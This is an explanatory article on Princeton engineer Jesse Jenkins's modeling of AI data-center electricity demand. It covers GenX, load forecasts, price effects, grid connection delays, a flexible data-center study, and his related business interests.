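# Jesse Jenkins on AI data-center power demand and the limits of the electricity grid

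## Jenkins's career, models and business interests

Jesse Jenkins is an energy systems engineer at Princeton University who studies how electricity grids grow and what it costs to make them cleaner. He leads the ZERO Lab, which builds computer models of regional and national power systems. In the last few years, public debate about those systems has turned to artificial intelligence. Companies train and run AI models in data centers, buildings full of processors that draw power day and night, and the largest new ones draw as much as a city. Utilities, legislators and technology companies want to know whether the grid can supply them, how soon, and who will pay. Jenkins had already spent a decade studying what to build when demand or policy changes, and he readily explains his answers on podcasts, on social media and before Congress. He also has a financial interest in the subject because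 he co-founded a company to supply data centers with clean power.

### From policy work to Princeton

After earning a degree in computer science and philosophy at the University of Oregon, Jenkins spent about six years as a policy advocate before turning to engineering. He first made the case for renewable energy to Oregon's utility commission and legislature, then advocated for federal climate and innovation policy at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank. He told the Princeton writer Molly Seltzer (2019) that policymakers kept raising questions about technology that existing research could not answer well, so he went to graduate school to build tools that could.

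Jenkins earned a master's degree in technology and policy and a doctorate in engineering systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The World Economic Forum's *Jesse Jenkins*, a profile from those years, describes his research on capacity expansion methods, which planners use to decide which power plants and lines to build. He and Nestor Sepulveda, a fellow researcher at MIT, developed the GenX model, which *Enhanced Decision Support for a Changing Electricity Landscape* (2017) describes in full. He held a fellowship at Harvard and joined the Princeton faculty in 2019. Princeton gave him tenure from July 2025, according to the Andlinger Center's *Jesse Jenkins and Egemen Kolemen earn promotions* (2025).

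The lab's name is short for Zero-carbon Energy systems Research and Optimization Laboratory, according to MIT Technology Review's *Jesse Jenkins*. Its early work, little of which concerned computing, covered the prospects of advanced geothermal power and nuclear fusion, and the effects of federal power plant rules and the hydrogen tax credit. Jenkins also leads the REPEAT Project, which models how federal energy policy affects supply, costs and emissions. Princeton Engineering's *Jesse Jenkins named as top 100 climate leader* (2024) reported that *TIME* magazine listed him twice that year for his influence on the clean energy transition. His research came to include AI as a new and very large source of demand on a system he was already modeling.

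Many of his remarks on the subject come from Shift Key, a weekly podcast that he hosted with Robinson Meyer, the founding executive editor of the climate news outlet Heatmap. The show's treatment of AI changed over time. After its tenth episode, in spring 2024, with the computing and energy expert Jonathan Koomey, Meyer thought there were rational reasons to doubt that AI would become a major source of electricity demand. By late 2026, in Heatmap's *Shift Key with Robinson Meyer*, he was introducing an episode on how AI had swallowed the American economy. On the podcast, Jenkins rounds numbers, argues from memory and gives opinions that aren't based on model runs, so his remarks there deserve less weight than his lab's published results.

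### Power, energy and capacity

Newspapers often confuse terms used in the debate over AI and the grid, such as gigawatt and gigawatt-hour. Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which a data center draws electricity, while gigawatt-hours measure energy, the amount it uses over time. A one-gigawatt data center running at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. If its average draw is 70% of its maximum, it uses about 6.1 terawatt-hours, but the grid must still be able to deliver the full gigawatt whenever the operator wants it.

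Jenkins told the energy podcaster David Roberts (2026), in *For data centers, a little flexibility goes a long way*, that a gigawatt is more than, or close to, what the whole Pittsburgh metropolitan area draws. A developer who asks for a gigawatt is asking the utility to connect as much demand as a large city's at a single point.

Engineers size a grid for its peak demand, the most power its customers use at any moment. PJM, the largest US grid operator and power market, serves a region from the Mid-Atlantic to the Great Lakes. Its demand reached 139 gigawatts during the long freeze of January 2026, compared with a winter record of 143 gigawatts a year earlier, according to Heatmap's *The Power Grid Just Passed Its Biggest Test in Years* (2026). A new one-gigawatt data center that runs through the peak adds demand equal to about 0.7% of that record.

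Power plants cannot all deliver their rated output at such moments. Gas plants break down or lose fuel to home heating, snow covers solar panels, and batteries run empty. Grid operators therefore credit each source with only part of its rating, called its accredited capacity. Jenkins said on the same episode that a supplier might need 180 or 250 megawatts of installed plant to support 100 megawatts of peak demand, depending on the mix. Those figures imply that the average installed megawatt counts for 40% to 56% of its rating.

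PJM's demand peaks in summer, but Jenkins noted that winter stress now determines the single annual rating PJM gives each source. He expects solar's winter rating to fall to zero over time. Batteries keep a fairly good rating because the sharpest winter peaks last two or three hours in the early morning, which a battery can cover if it has charged beforehand. Two grid operators in the middle of the country, MISO and SPP, already rate each source separately by season, which gives solar a substantial credit in summer and much less in winter.

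PJM buys accredited capacity at auction, paying power sources in advance to be available at the peak. The auction aims to run about three years ahead so that investors have time to build, according to the Kleinman Center's *North America's Looming Electricity Supply Shortages*. This schedule caused little strain for years. As recently as 2020, PJM had "almost an embarrassing amount" of surplus power, said Tom Rutigliano, a participant in the region's policy talks, in the Kleinman Center's *How PJM Is Grappling with Data Center Power Demand*. Data center demand then grew while the surplus was shrinking and the market was planning about three years ahead.

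A data center needs both enough capacity in the region and wires that can carry the power to its site, and Jenkins treats these as separate problems. Projects wait in an interconnection queue for the necessary studies and upgrades. Regional grid operators run the queues for power plants under federal oversight, whereas large customers apply to the local owner of the transmission lines. Jenkins told Roberts that each owner handles these applications differently.

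### How GenX works

GenX is a capacity expansion model, which finds the cheapest mix of power plants, storage and lines to build and run under given constraints. Teams at Princeton, MIT and New York University now maintain it together, according to its documentation, and anyone can download the code. Jenkins described the work to Seltzer as a search for "the lowest cost way to build out the electricity system" under stated assumptions about technology and within the engineering limits that keep the grid reliable.

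The user begins by dividing the territory into zones and supplying data for each. The GenX input files hold

- the demand in every zone and hour, in megawatts;
- the cost and performance of each kind of plant and battery, and the price of fuel;
- the share of its rating that each wind or solar farm can produce in each hour, which is where the weather comes in;
- the capacity of the lines between zones and the cost of enlarging them;
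- policies such as a cap on carbon dioxide or a minimum share of renewable energy.

A companion program, PowerGenome, assembles much of this for the United States from federal data, including the hourly demand profiles.

GenX then minimizes the total annual cost of the system. GenX's *Generating the model* lists the components of that cost. Investment costs include the annualized cost of new plants, storage and transmission, plus fixed upkeep. Operating costs include fuel, other running costs and the expense of starting up large plants. The total also includes penalties for any demand the system fails to serve and any reserves it fails to hold. The user sets the penalty for unserved demand, and the program leaves demand unserved only where supplying it would cost more than the penalty.

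The central constraint is a balance that must hold in every zone and every hour:

*generation + storage discharge − storage charging + imports − exports − line losses + unserved demand = demand*

The full equation treats customers who can shift their consumption like a battery, because delaying use lowers demand now and raises it later. Other constraints limit how fast a plant can change its output, how much power a line can carry and how much a wind farm can produce on a still day. Two more constraints concern reliability. One requires operating reserves, which are plants held ready for forecasting errors and sudden failures. The other, a capacity reserve margin, requires each region to own more accredited capacity, which is what PJM buys at auction, than its expected peak demand.

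If a user adds a data center that draws a constant gigawatt in one zone, demand there rises by 1,000 megawatts in all 8,760 hours of the year. In most hours existing plants can generate more, and the added cost is mainly fuel. In the tightest hours they have no spare capacity, so the model must add a gas turbine, a battery, or a bigger line from the next zone. A battery may be cheapest if the shortage lasts three hours, but it loses much of its value during two weeks of frost, when there is little surplus power to recharge it, and the cheapest choice changes. GenX evaluates all these options together because each investment changes the value of the others.

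The results show what to build and retire, how every plant runs through the year, the flows between zones, emissions and total cost. According to the MIT Energy Initiative, GenX also produces prices for energy and capacity. The energy price is the cost of serving one more megawatt-hour at a particular place and time.

*Are EVs Cleaner Than We Think?* (2025), a study of emissions from charging electric cars, used GenX to represent the western US grid in 2030 with 11 zones and all 8,760 hours of the year, along with state clean energy rules and federal tax credits. Eleven zones is coarse for a grid that size, but any model of this kind must be simplified somewhat to finish its calculation in reasonable time. Many studies also replace the full year with a few representative weeks, each weighted to stand for many others.

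### What the model cannot tell

GenX takes demand growth as an assumption. The user enters demand in megawatts before the run begins, and the GenX *User Guide* groups demand with cost and policy among the assumptions. The program can cut demand at a price or shift it by some hours, but it does not calculate how many data centers companies will build. If Jenkins's lab finds that AI raises electricity costs by some amount, that finding depends on the demand growth the lab assumed. Evidence for that growth has to come from outside GenX, and any error in the assumption carries through to the cost estimate.

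The modeling is also weak on geography. *Understanding the Role and Design Space of Demand Sinks* (2023), another GenX study, left out power flows within each zone and simplified those between zones to keep the calculation manageable. Such a run would not show a single overloaded line near a substation, which can delay a data center for years. For their December 2025 study of flexible data centers, Jenkins and his partners used a separate model of power flows on a real utility's network.

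GenX also simplifies time and human behavior. Its list of limitations includes the assumptions of rational decisions, perfect markets and perfect foresight, and the program uses one representative year for each planning period. A frost that occurs once in ten or twenty years affects the results only if the user includes that weather in the data. Local opposition or a backlog of turbine orders has no effect unless the user enters it as a cap on what the program may build. Jenkins was aware of such obstacles by 2019, when he told Seltzer that winning public consent for large amounts of new infrastructure is one of the places "where we might get held up".

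These simplifications mostly lower GenX's cost estimates, because a planner who sees the future and owns everything builds more cheaply than rival companies, regulators and utilities do. The estimates are therefore closer to a lower bound than to a forecast. Comparisons between two runs are more reliable, since both contain many of the same errors. The model best supports claims such as that one policy costs more than another under identical assumptions.

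### Firma Power and other interests

On the February 13, 2026, episode of Heatmap's Shift Key, Jenkins said he was stepping down as regular co-host to make time for Firma Power, a startup he had founded with Scott Burger and Brent Alderfer. He said he would return as an occasional guest. He described the company as working to supply "clean, reliable electricity to data centers" by getting more usable capacity from wind, solar and storage projects that buyers often overlook. He called this the fastest way to add capacity to the grid.

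An undated company listing, Climatebase's *Firma Power*, lists a staff of six to ten people. It describes a business that combines renewable plants, storage and backup sources into portfolios and sells their reliable capacity to data centers and other large customers. The company's software, FirmaOS, selects the projects by least-cost optimization and checks whether the grid can deliver their power. Jenkins does similar work at Princeton, but Firma does it for customers.

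He also advises Emerald AI, which sells flexible-computing software that lowers a data center's power draw when the grid is short of power. Google, which runs data centers, and GE, which made gas turbines, were founding members of his lab's industry consortium, along with the clean energy group ClearPath, according to Princeton University's *Google, GE, ClearPath have joined a new Princeton research consortium* (2022). The members' interests differ, since a turbine maker gains from the rush to gas that Jenkins criticizes.

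Firma Power gains if data center demand keeps growing, if grid operators give generous accreditation to wind, solar and batteries, and if they let data centers that procure their own capacity connect sooner. Jenkins publicly argues for this last policy, and he calls the alternative, gas plants built on the data center's own site, a sign of desperation. Emerald AI gains if regulators reward flexibility, which he also favors.

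None of this shows that Jenkins's business shaped his opinions. He was advocating renewable energy in Oregon long before he had a company to sell it, so it is more likely that he founded the firm on views he already held. The open code also helps, because a skeptic with a study's input files can rerun it under other assumptions. Skeptics cannot do the same with a podcast remark about which option is fastest or which projects will fail. On those points he is an expert with a business interest in the answer, and his estimates need support from people who do not share that interest.

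## Forecasts of AI power demand and what growth does to electricity prices

Running a model like GenX requires an estimate of future demand. Jenkins has publicly offered such estimates since 2025. In an earlier podcast on the subject, a guest provided the views on forecasting.

In April 2024, Jenkins and Meyer spoke with Jonathan Koomey on Shift Key's *A Skeptic's Take on AI and Energy Growth* (2024). Utilities and technology companies had begun to argue that AI would overwhelm electricity markets, and the three discussed whether this was true or a sales pitch for gas plants. Koomey, who was skeptical, had belonged to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory team that debunked a 1999 claim by a couple of researchers that the internet would use half of all US power within a decade, according to Latitude Media's *A skeptic's take on AI electricity load growth*. The Shift Key episode's published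 description doesn't attribute a forecast to Jenkins, so the episode is poor evidence that he once shared Koomey's doubts.

By July 2025, Jenkins, Farbes and Haley had projected in *Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill On The US Energy Transition* (2025) that US electricity consumption would grow by 2.0% a year from 2024 to 2035, or 25% in total, compared with 0.4% a year between 2005 and 2024. On Shift Key's *Why We’re Worried About Electricity Prices* (2025), Jenkins said growth could be faster if data centers expanded as much as the AI industry expects or hopes. The study's high-demand case, which draws on a May 2024 Goldman Sachs report, adds 257 terawatt-hours of data center use in 2030 and 356 in 2035.

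In March 2026 Jenkins told Roberts that the growth was "very real" and would most likely add more than 100 gigawatts to peak demand by 2030. Both this figure and his earlier estimate of 2% annual growth cover all US demand, including electric cars, factories and homes, not just AI. The 2% refers to energy rather than peak demand, so the two can be compared only roughly. The national summer peak is a little over 800 gigawatts. Growth of 2% a year would add about 85 gigawatts to it in five years, while an extra 100 gigawatts implies growth of about 2.3% a year. If the two figures are comparable, Jenkins had raised his estimate slightly.

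His estimate is still well below the utilities' own. The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up the five-year forecasts that planners file with federal regulators. The 2022 forecasts totaled 24 gigawatts of growth in peak demand. Those in its *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) totaled 166 gigawatts, roughly 90 from data centers.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Utilities learn about future data centers mostly from the developers who ask them for power. A developer who wants one site may apply to several utilities to see which can connect it soonest or most cheaply, and each utility may count the project in its forecast. Other developers apply without a tenant. On the July 2025 episode, Meyer described merchant developers who secure land, and sometimes power, and expect to find a technology company to occupy the building later. His source was an interview with Meta's former head of energy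 strategy. The consultancy London Economics International (2025) concluded that this way of doing business leads to forecasts that are too high.

Grid Strategies tried to measure how much utilities overestimate data center demand. Independent analysts expected about 65 gigawatts of new demand from data centers by 2030, while utilities expected 90, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*. The utilities may therefore be overstating it by as much as 40%, Canary Media reported. Using the lower figure and keeping the utilities' forecasts for other growth reduces the national total from 166 gigawatts to 141, which is still well within Jenkins's "100 plus".

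Forecasts can also get the timing wrong. Jenkins told Roberts that a gigawatt data center starts up in stages over probably two or three years. If one opens in 2028 with a third of its equipment and adds another third each year, a forecast that counts the full gigawatt from opening day will be 667 megawatts too high in 2028, 333 too high in 2029 and correct in 2030. A forecast that does this for dozens of sites can be far too high for the next few years, even if it is about right for the end of the decade.

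Forecasters can also mistake a site's rated power for what it uses. Utilities have assumed that new large customers will average 96% of their maximum draw, which John Wilson of Grid Strategies called unrealistic. Astrid Atkinson, chief executive of the grid software company Camus and a partner in Jenkins's study of flexible data centers, told Roberts that most data centers probably average about 40%. If she is right, a one-gigawatt site uses 3.5 terawatt-hours a year, and a forecast that assumes full power would put it at 8.76, two and a half times too high. Forecasts in gigawatts are also hard to compare with forecasts in terawatt-hours, because the conversion depends on the average draw assumed. The 356 terawatt-hours in the REPEAT Project's high-demand case would take 41 gigawatts of data centers running at full power, or 102 gigawatts at 40%.

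A one-gigawatt data center that averages 40% of its capacity may still draw most of that gigawatt on a hot afternoon, when its cooling equipment uses the most power. Atkinson also said that centers used to train AI models run at full power for a time and may then switch off. Low average use is a good reason to distrust forecasts of energy use, but a weaker reason to distrust a forecast of peak demand like the one Jenkins gave in March 2026.

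### Koomey's objections and the measured record

That same month, Koomey's *New report out today* (2026) summarized a guide for regulators that he had written with the nonprofit GridLab. He argued that nobody knows how much computing people will want or how efficient it will become, that duplicate requests may inflate forecasts, and that analysts have overestimated computing's energy use for decades. But by his own figures, data centers' share of US electricity use grew fast, from about 2% in 2020 to about 4.4% in 2023. The chipmaker NVIDIA paid for an earlier guide he co-wrote, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), and AMD, Amazon and Microsoft have funded other work of his. It isn't obvious whether those companies would want his estimates to be high or low.

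Koomey's more specific complaint is that demand is growing in only some places. In an August 2026 talk, *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (Koomey, 2026), he showed that demand had grown significantly in only one of four major Ohio utility areas in recent years, and he said that many states had seen no growth at all. However, Aldern (2026) reported in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* that the largest class of data centers takes 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states. Jenkins's national totals are compatible with both observations, but a regulator in a state without growth should not apply them there.

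In January 2026, PJM lowered its forecasts through 2032, cutting the 2028 summer peak by 4.4 gigawatts, or 2.6%, Utility Dive reported. PJM attributed the cuts to stricter vetting of planned data centers and weaker forecasts for electric cars and the economy. But it raised its ten-year growth forecast from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, which would bring the peak to about 222 gigawatts in 2036. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies interpreted the near-term cuts as delays and saw no weakness in demand. Lower near-term forecasts combined with faster long-term growth would be expected if planners had assumed projects would start too early.

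Planners have also greatly underestimated demand growth. In 2021, PJM forecast that summer peak demand would grow by just 0.3% a year for a decade, according to E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*.

A better test is to compare forecasts with measured demand. PJM (2026) did this for the large loads, mostly data centers, that it had forecast for the July 2025 peak. In the four utility zones with published measurements, the forecasts totaled 7,566 megawatts and the actual loads 8,167, about 8% more. Dominion's zone, which includes the data center cluster in northern Virginia, drew 12% more than forecast. This counts against the idea that planners always overestimate demand, but it tests forecasts only one year ahead, when most of the buildings already exist. Duplicate and speculative projects distort forecasts for later years.

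PJM has no interconnection queue for customers and relies on utilities to report expected new demand. In September PJM (2026) began reviewing requests from 12 utilities for its next forecast, using new guidelines for judging how likely each project is to be built.

Other forecasts have risen sharply. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) reports that the research firm BNEF expects US data center demand of about 118 gigawatts by 2030 and 207 by 2033. Those figures include existing data centers, so they aren't directly comparable with Jenkins's growth figure. BNEF's model counts chips, which avoids the duplicate requests because a chip can only go into one building. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports that BNEF also published a July forecast of 194 gigawatts by 2035, which is lower than its own chip-based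 figure for 2033. The July forecast was also 83% higher than the firm's December one, and a change that large in seven months is reason for some distrust, whatever the method.

Berkeley Lab researchers expect data centers to use up to 15% of US electricity by 2030, compared with 5% in 2024, according to *GETs, demand response can ease near-term data center electricity price pressure* (Howland, 2026). If total consumption grew by only 2% a year, data centers would need about 94% of the growth to reach 15%, leaving almost none for electric cars, factories or homes. So if data centers do reach 15%, the 2% annual growth that Jenkins and his co-authors projected in 2025 is too low for this decade.

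The 2% growth rate has held up so far. *Synapse Electricity Snapshot 2026* (Knight, 2026) reports that electricity sales rose by more than 2% in both 2024 and 2025. Jenkins's estimate of 100 gigawatts by 2030 now looks moderate, and more likely to be too low than too high unless the AI boom ends.

### Why Jenkins expects higher prices

On the July 2025 episode, Jenkins and Meyer argued that demand was rising while every source of new supply faced problems. Buyers of gas turbines had to wait until about 2030. Exports took 10% to 12% of US gas production, and terminals under construction could raise that share by another ten percentage points. Federal forecasters expected the price of gas to double, from $2.20 per million British thermal units in 2024 to $4.40 in 2026. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025, cut tax credits for wind and solar.

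The market's design spreads these costs widely. In PJM and similar markets, the grid operator calls on the cheapest plants first, then adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. They all earn the price of the most expensive plant needed. Gas supplied about 43% of US electricity in 2023, but Jenkins guessed that it sets PJM's price two-thirds of the time or more.

An efficient gas plant burns roughly 7 million British thermal units to make a megawatt-hour, so the forecast doubling of gas prices would raise its fuel cost from about $15 to $31. Whenever that plant sets the market price, buyers pay the extra $15 on nuclear, coal and wind power too. If it sets the price two-thirds of the time, the average price rises by about $10 per megawatt-hour. Customers of a traditional regulated utility instead pay the average cost of generation, which would rise by about $6.60 per megawatt-hour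 with gas at 43% of the mix. New demand also raises the market price by making the grid operator use more expensive plants in more hours.

Jenkins also expected payments for capacity, which PJM buys at auction, to climb from about $4 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to around $40, and retail bills to rise by 20% to 30%. The $40 looks too high. The auction price he cited, $329 per megawatt per day, comes to about $120,000 a year for each megawatt of peak demand, or $23 per megawatt-hour for customers whose average use is 60% of their peak. That is still a sixfold increase, but if he based the retail estimate on the $40, it is too high as well.

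### The REPEAT Project's analysis of the 2025 law

Jenkins's team modeled one part of this argument, the budget law. They combined maps of where plants and lines could go with models that find the cheapest way to run the whole energy system, and compared the results under different policies. In the Executive Repeal scenario, the Trump administration scraps climate rules and freezes unspent funds, but Congress keeps the tax credits. The two scenarios for the law, one for the House version and one for the final text, add Congress's cuts to those changes. The team also modeled a continuation of Biden-era policies and a benchmark that reaches net-zero emissions by 2050.

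| Scenario | Emissions below 2005 level, 2030 | Emissions below 2005 level, 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden-era policies continue | 25–27% | 40–44% |
| Executive Repeal | 22% | 32% |
| House version of the law | 18% | 24% |
| Final law | 20% | 25% |

The REPEAT Project's headline results compare the final law with the Executive Repeal scenario, so they exclude the effect of the administration's own actions. The project estimates that the law reduces new solar by about 29 gigawatts and new wind by 43 gigawatts through 2030. By 2035, the reductions grow to about 140 gigawatts of solar and 160 gigawatts of wind. The losses are smaller at first partly because developers hurry to finish projects before the credits end. Clean generation in 2035 is lower by more than 820 terawatt-hours, which is more than the US nuclear fleet now produces in a year. Annual greenhouse gas emissions are higher by roughly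 190 million metric tons in 2030 and 470 million in 2035.

Household energy costs rise by about $165 a year (7.5%) in 2030 and more than $280 (over 13%) in 2035. (A chart in the same study has $159 for 2030, which fits the 7.5% better.) These figures cover all household energy, not just electricity. The model holds fuel prices fixed however much gas the country burns, but the team noted that higher gas use would probably push prices up further.

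Two other groups also found losses. Energy Innovation's *Updated Economic Impacts of U.S. Senate Passed One Big Beautiful Bill Act* put the household cost at $170 a year by 2035, well below the REPEAT figure. MIT's Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research (MIT CEEPR, 2026) found that 74% of the new clean capacity expected under the earlier tax credits would still get built, with onshore wind making up most of the shortfall. Wind also loses more in the REPEAT results. The finding that wind would be hurt therefore looks fairly reliable, but the dollar figure for households looks much less certain.

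The Hewlett Foundation funded the REPEAT study, which did not go through formal peer review. Jenkins disclosed equity in several energy companies, including the geothermal developer Eavor, whose technology kept its subsidies under the law. In August 2026 the REPEAT Project still listed the July 2025 study as its latest report. According to Knight, developers added 49 gigawatts of wind, solar and batteries in 2025 and planned more than 70 for 2026. But a rush to beat the deadlines would produce the same numbers, so they are weak evidence about 2035.

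### Whether growth raises or lowers rates

Research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory seems to contradict Jenkins, because it found that load growth has often lowered average electricity rates. Growth can do this by spreading a utility's fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on wires and plants and sells 10 terawatt-hours, so that fixed costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data center that averages 40% use adds 3.5 terawatt-hours. If the utility can serve it without building anything, fixed costs fall to 7.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility must spend an extra $350 million a year, rates stay the same, and if it must spend more than that, everyone's rate rises. If the data center ran at full power all year, the utility could spend up to an extra $876 million a year before rates rose.

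Jenkins made the same point in July 2025. He estimated that fixed costs are about half of a retail bill, and said that demand growth can lower rates if utilities use existing equipment better and add fixed costs more slowly than demand grows. The Berkeley finding describes past growth, much of which arrived while grids had capacity to spare. It conflicts with what he said about shortages only if it is read as a forecast. Jenkins was talking about a period when developers can't build or connect plants fast enough, and in PJM a shortage raises the price of every megawatt-hour in the market.

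A new data center can lower a state's average electricity rate without lowering anyone's bill, because large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households do.

Recent evidence from PJM's region supports Jenkins on the direction of prices. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission attributed rising prices there to load growth combined with plant retirements and slow construction of new supply. In August, Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* that PJM's wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion so far in 2026. The 9% in the title is about $5 billion, so data centers account for a substantial but minority share of these costs.

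Elsewhere, electricity prices could rise or fall. Analysts at the consultancy Brattle calculated that a large new customer can cut other customers' rates by as much as 6% or raise them by as much as 9%, according to Roberts (2026), in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. They found that most of the difference depends on regulators' choices, such as whether a data center must pay a minimum bill even when it uses less power than it asked for.

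## How the grid delays computing capacity, and the case for flexible data centers

AI companies can use more power only as fast as the grid can connect them. Jenkins told Roberts that every large data center must overcome both a shortage of transmission to its site and a shortage of accredited capacity in its region.

A data center that draws as much power as a city changes how power flows across the network, so a distant transmission line can overload even if the local substation is big enough. The transmission owner studies each request to connect and usually upgrades the grid until no line could ever limit the customer's power use. Five years ago, Jenkins said, a 50-megawatt data center was a big one, and developers could look for places where the grid had spare capacity. Few places have enough spare capacity for a data center that needs a gigawatt.

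The capacity shortage is regional, so a better site in the same region doesn't solve it. PJM's capacity auction for 2027–28 bought 6.6 gigawatts less than the region needs for reliability, according to a Federal Energy Regulatory Commission order (FERC, 2026). PJM then planned an emergency purchase of 6.8 gigawatts. In November, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that PJM might buy as little as 0.63 gigawatts after utilities cut their forecasts for large customers. The size of the shortage therefore depends heavily on how many planned data centers get built.

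*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) puts the wait for grid power at three to seven years, while a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build. Jenkins co-wrote the December 2025 study, a joint project of his lab, Camus Energy and the grid-modeling company encoord.

The waits run at the same time, so the longest one sets the opening date. Suppose the building takes two years, new capacity takes five, and a line upgrade takes seven. The data center opens at full power in year seven, even if the developer finds capacity sooner. If the developer instead avoids the wait for the line upgrade, the data center opens in year five. It can open in year two only if the developer solves both problems.

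### What a year of delay costs

Jenkins describes the grid as causing a delay that costs money, and he doesn't claim that it sets a fixed limit on computing. Utilities can build lines and plants, and developers can pay to avoid waiting for them. Atkinson told Roberts that getting a gigawatt online a year earlier is worth about $7 billion, or nearly $600 million a month.

Her figure looks more like revenue than profit. The December study assumes that a data center takes in $8 billion a year in revenue per gigawatt and keeps 45% of it before interest, taxes and depreciation. After discounting future earnings and subtracting what the site could have earned with the power it could get anyway, the study estimates that each year gained is worth about $1.5 billion to $2.2 billion per gigawatt.

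The study's approach adds $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion to the lifetime cost of a 500-megawatt site, but opening the site three to five years sooner produces an estimated net gain of $0.9 billion to $4.3 billion. The case for paying to open sooner depends on AI companies earning roughly what they expect. If revenue is only $4 million per megawatt, a developer needs about three years of extra operation to break even.

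### How the December 2025 study worked

The team placed a 500-megawatt data center at each of six candidate sites in one PJM utility's territory, usually testing one site at a time. The utility supplied a model of its network on condition of anonymity, and the authors gave the sites animal names. They used three layers of modeling:

- **The region.** GenX found the cheapest way to expand PJM's power supply by 2030. The team compared a case with 24 gigawatts of new data centers against one with about 12 to find the cost of the difference.
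- **The network.** encoord's software simulated the utility's grid for all 8,760 hours of a year. It also simulated the loss of each generator, major line and transformer in turn, and reduced deliveries to the data center wherever such a failure would overload something else.
- **The site.** A program called REopt chose the cheapest batteries, solar panels and gas generators to cover the hours when the network could not deliver enough power.

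Under the proposal, a data center would get a flexible grid connection. The utility guarantees some of its power at all times (firm service) and supplies the rest except in limited hours when the grid is constrained (conditional firm service). In those hours, the data center runs on batteries or generators, or slows its computing. This arrangement lets it open before the utility upgrades the lines.

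The other part, bring-your-own capacity, addresses the regional shortage by having the data center itself procure accredited capacity to cover its firm service. The data center can contract with wind and solar projects already in the interconnection queue, install equipment on site, or pay for a virtual power plant, which is a group of home batteries, car chargers and other small devices that one operator controls together.

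### The hours

Four of the six sites had transmission limits. The last column below adds the 32 hours a year when the region is short of generation in the GenX model.

| Site | Power the lines can always carry (MW) | Hours of transmission limits per year | Longest transmission event (hours) | Total hours, with generation shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | 154 | 35 | 16 | 67 |
| Pony | 314 | 13 | 5 | 45 |
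| Whale | 322 | 11 | 4 | 43 |
| Koala | 326 | 7 | 4 | 39 |
| Shark and Snake | 500 | 0 | none | 32 |

Even Hare's 67 hours are only 0.76% of the year. In adding up the hours, the team assumed that transmission limits and generation shortfalls never coincide, because it couldn't calculate how often they would.

The length of an event matters more than the annual total. Hare's data center draws at most 435 megawatts, so when the lines can carry only 154, it needs up to 281 megawatts from other sources. Its longest event requires 2,299 megawatt-hours over 16 hours. The study gives it a battery that holds 572 megawatt-hours, 60 megawatts of gas generators, and computing that can drop by a quarter, or 109 megawatts, for up to ten hours. Together these could supply or save about 2,600 megawatt-hours, enough to cover the event, while the battery alone would cover only a quarter of it.

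Brancucci and colleagues argue that the same equipment can also cover the generation shortfalls, which last up to 16 hours each. In their supporting example, computing can slow for 100 hours a year, but Hare's equipment plan allows only 20. Transmission limits at Hare could use up those 20 hours before a generation shortfall occurs.

Bringing capacity is also difficult. The authors estimate that each 500-megawatt data center could procure 158 megawatts of accredited capacity off site within two years. Solar would provide 118 megawatts of this, which takes 2,000 megawatts of panels because PJM credits solar at about 6% of its rating. The off-site capacity is enough for Hare, which has only 154 megawatts of firm service to cover. Koala's better connection gives it 326 megawatts of firm service, so on-site gas generators have to cover the rest.

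This plan can't work for every data center in the forecast. The 24 gigawatts of new demand is equivalent to 48 data centers of this size, which would need 96 gigawatts of solar in total. The study's regional model allows at most 32 gigawatts of solar, enough for 16 of them.

### The money

Serving another gigawatt with ordinary firm service raises PJM's annual supply costs by $764 million in the study's 2030 model year. This covers capacity and energy but not local transmission upgrades. At the study's assumed average use of 80%, it comes to about $109 per megawatt-hour.

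| Item | $ million per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Added cost with ordinary firm service | 764 |
| Avoided by making 20% of the new demand conditional | 78 |
| Capacity the data center pays for | 326 |
| Energy the data center pays for | 329 |
| Remaining cost | 31 |

The three offsets total $733 million, or 96% of the added cost. The capacity figure is based on 800 megawatts of firm service at $1,116 per megawatt per day for 365 days. That price is more than three times the $329 Jenkins cited in 2025 and exceeds PJM's price cap, which the authors assume regulators would raise.

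The 96% figure overstates the value of flexibility, because a data center with an ordinary connection would also pay for its energy, and for capacity at the auction price. Flexibility saves $78 million, about a tenth of the added cost. Data centers covered 91% to 101% of their costs in all of the paper's cases, including one with no flexibility.

Bring-your-own capacity helps other customers mainly by keeping the auction price down, because new supply arrives together with new demand. In a market that buys 150,000 megawatts, a rise of just $10 per megawatt per day costs customers about $550 million a year. The benefit depends on the capacity being additional, but the proposal lets data centers contract with projects already in the queue, some of which would have been built anyway. A data center that contracts with one of those projects takes supply that others would have bought, and the price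 rises.

### How far to trust the results

Google funded the study and reviewed it before publication. Atkinson told St. John in *PJM needs flexible data centers. Here's a blueprint* that Camus and encoord both sell products for this kind of connection. The study lists its authors without affiliations, so readers aren't told that Scott Burger is Jenkins's partner in Firma Power. It also presents Firma as a real-world example of the clean power portfolios it describes, without mentioning either man's stake. When they discussed the study with Roberts in March 2026, Jenkins disclosed that he had started Firma, and Atkinson mentioned that he advises Emerald AI. The missing disclosure doesn't make the power-flow results wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them because the network data are confidential.

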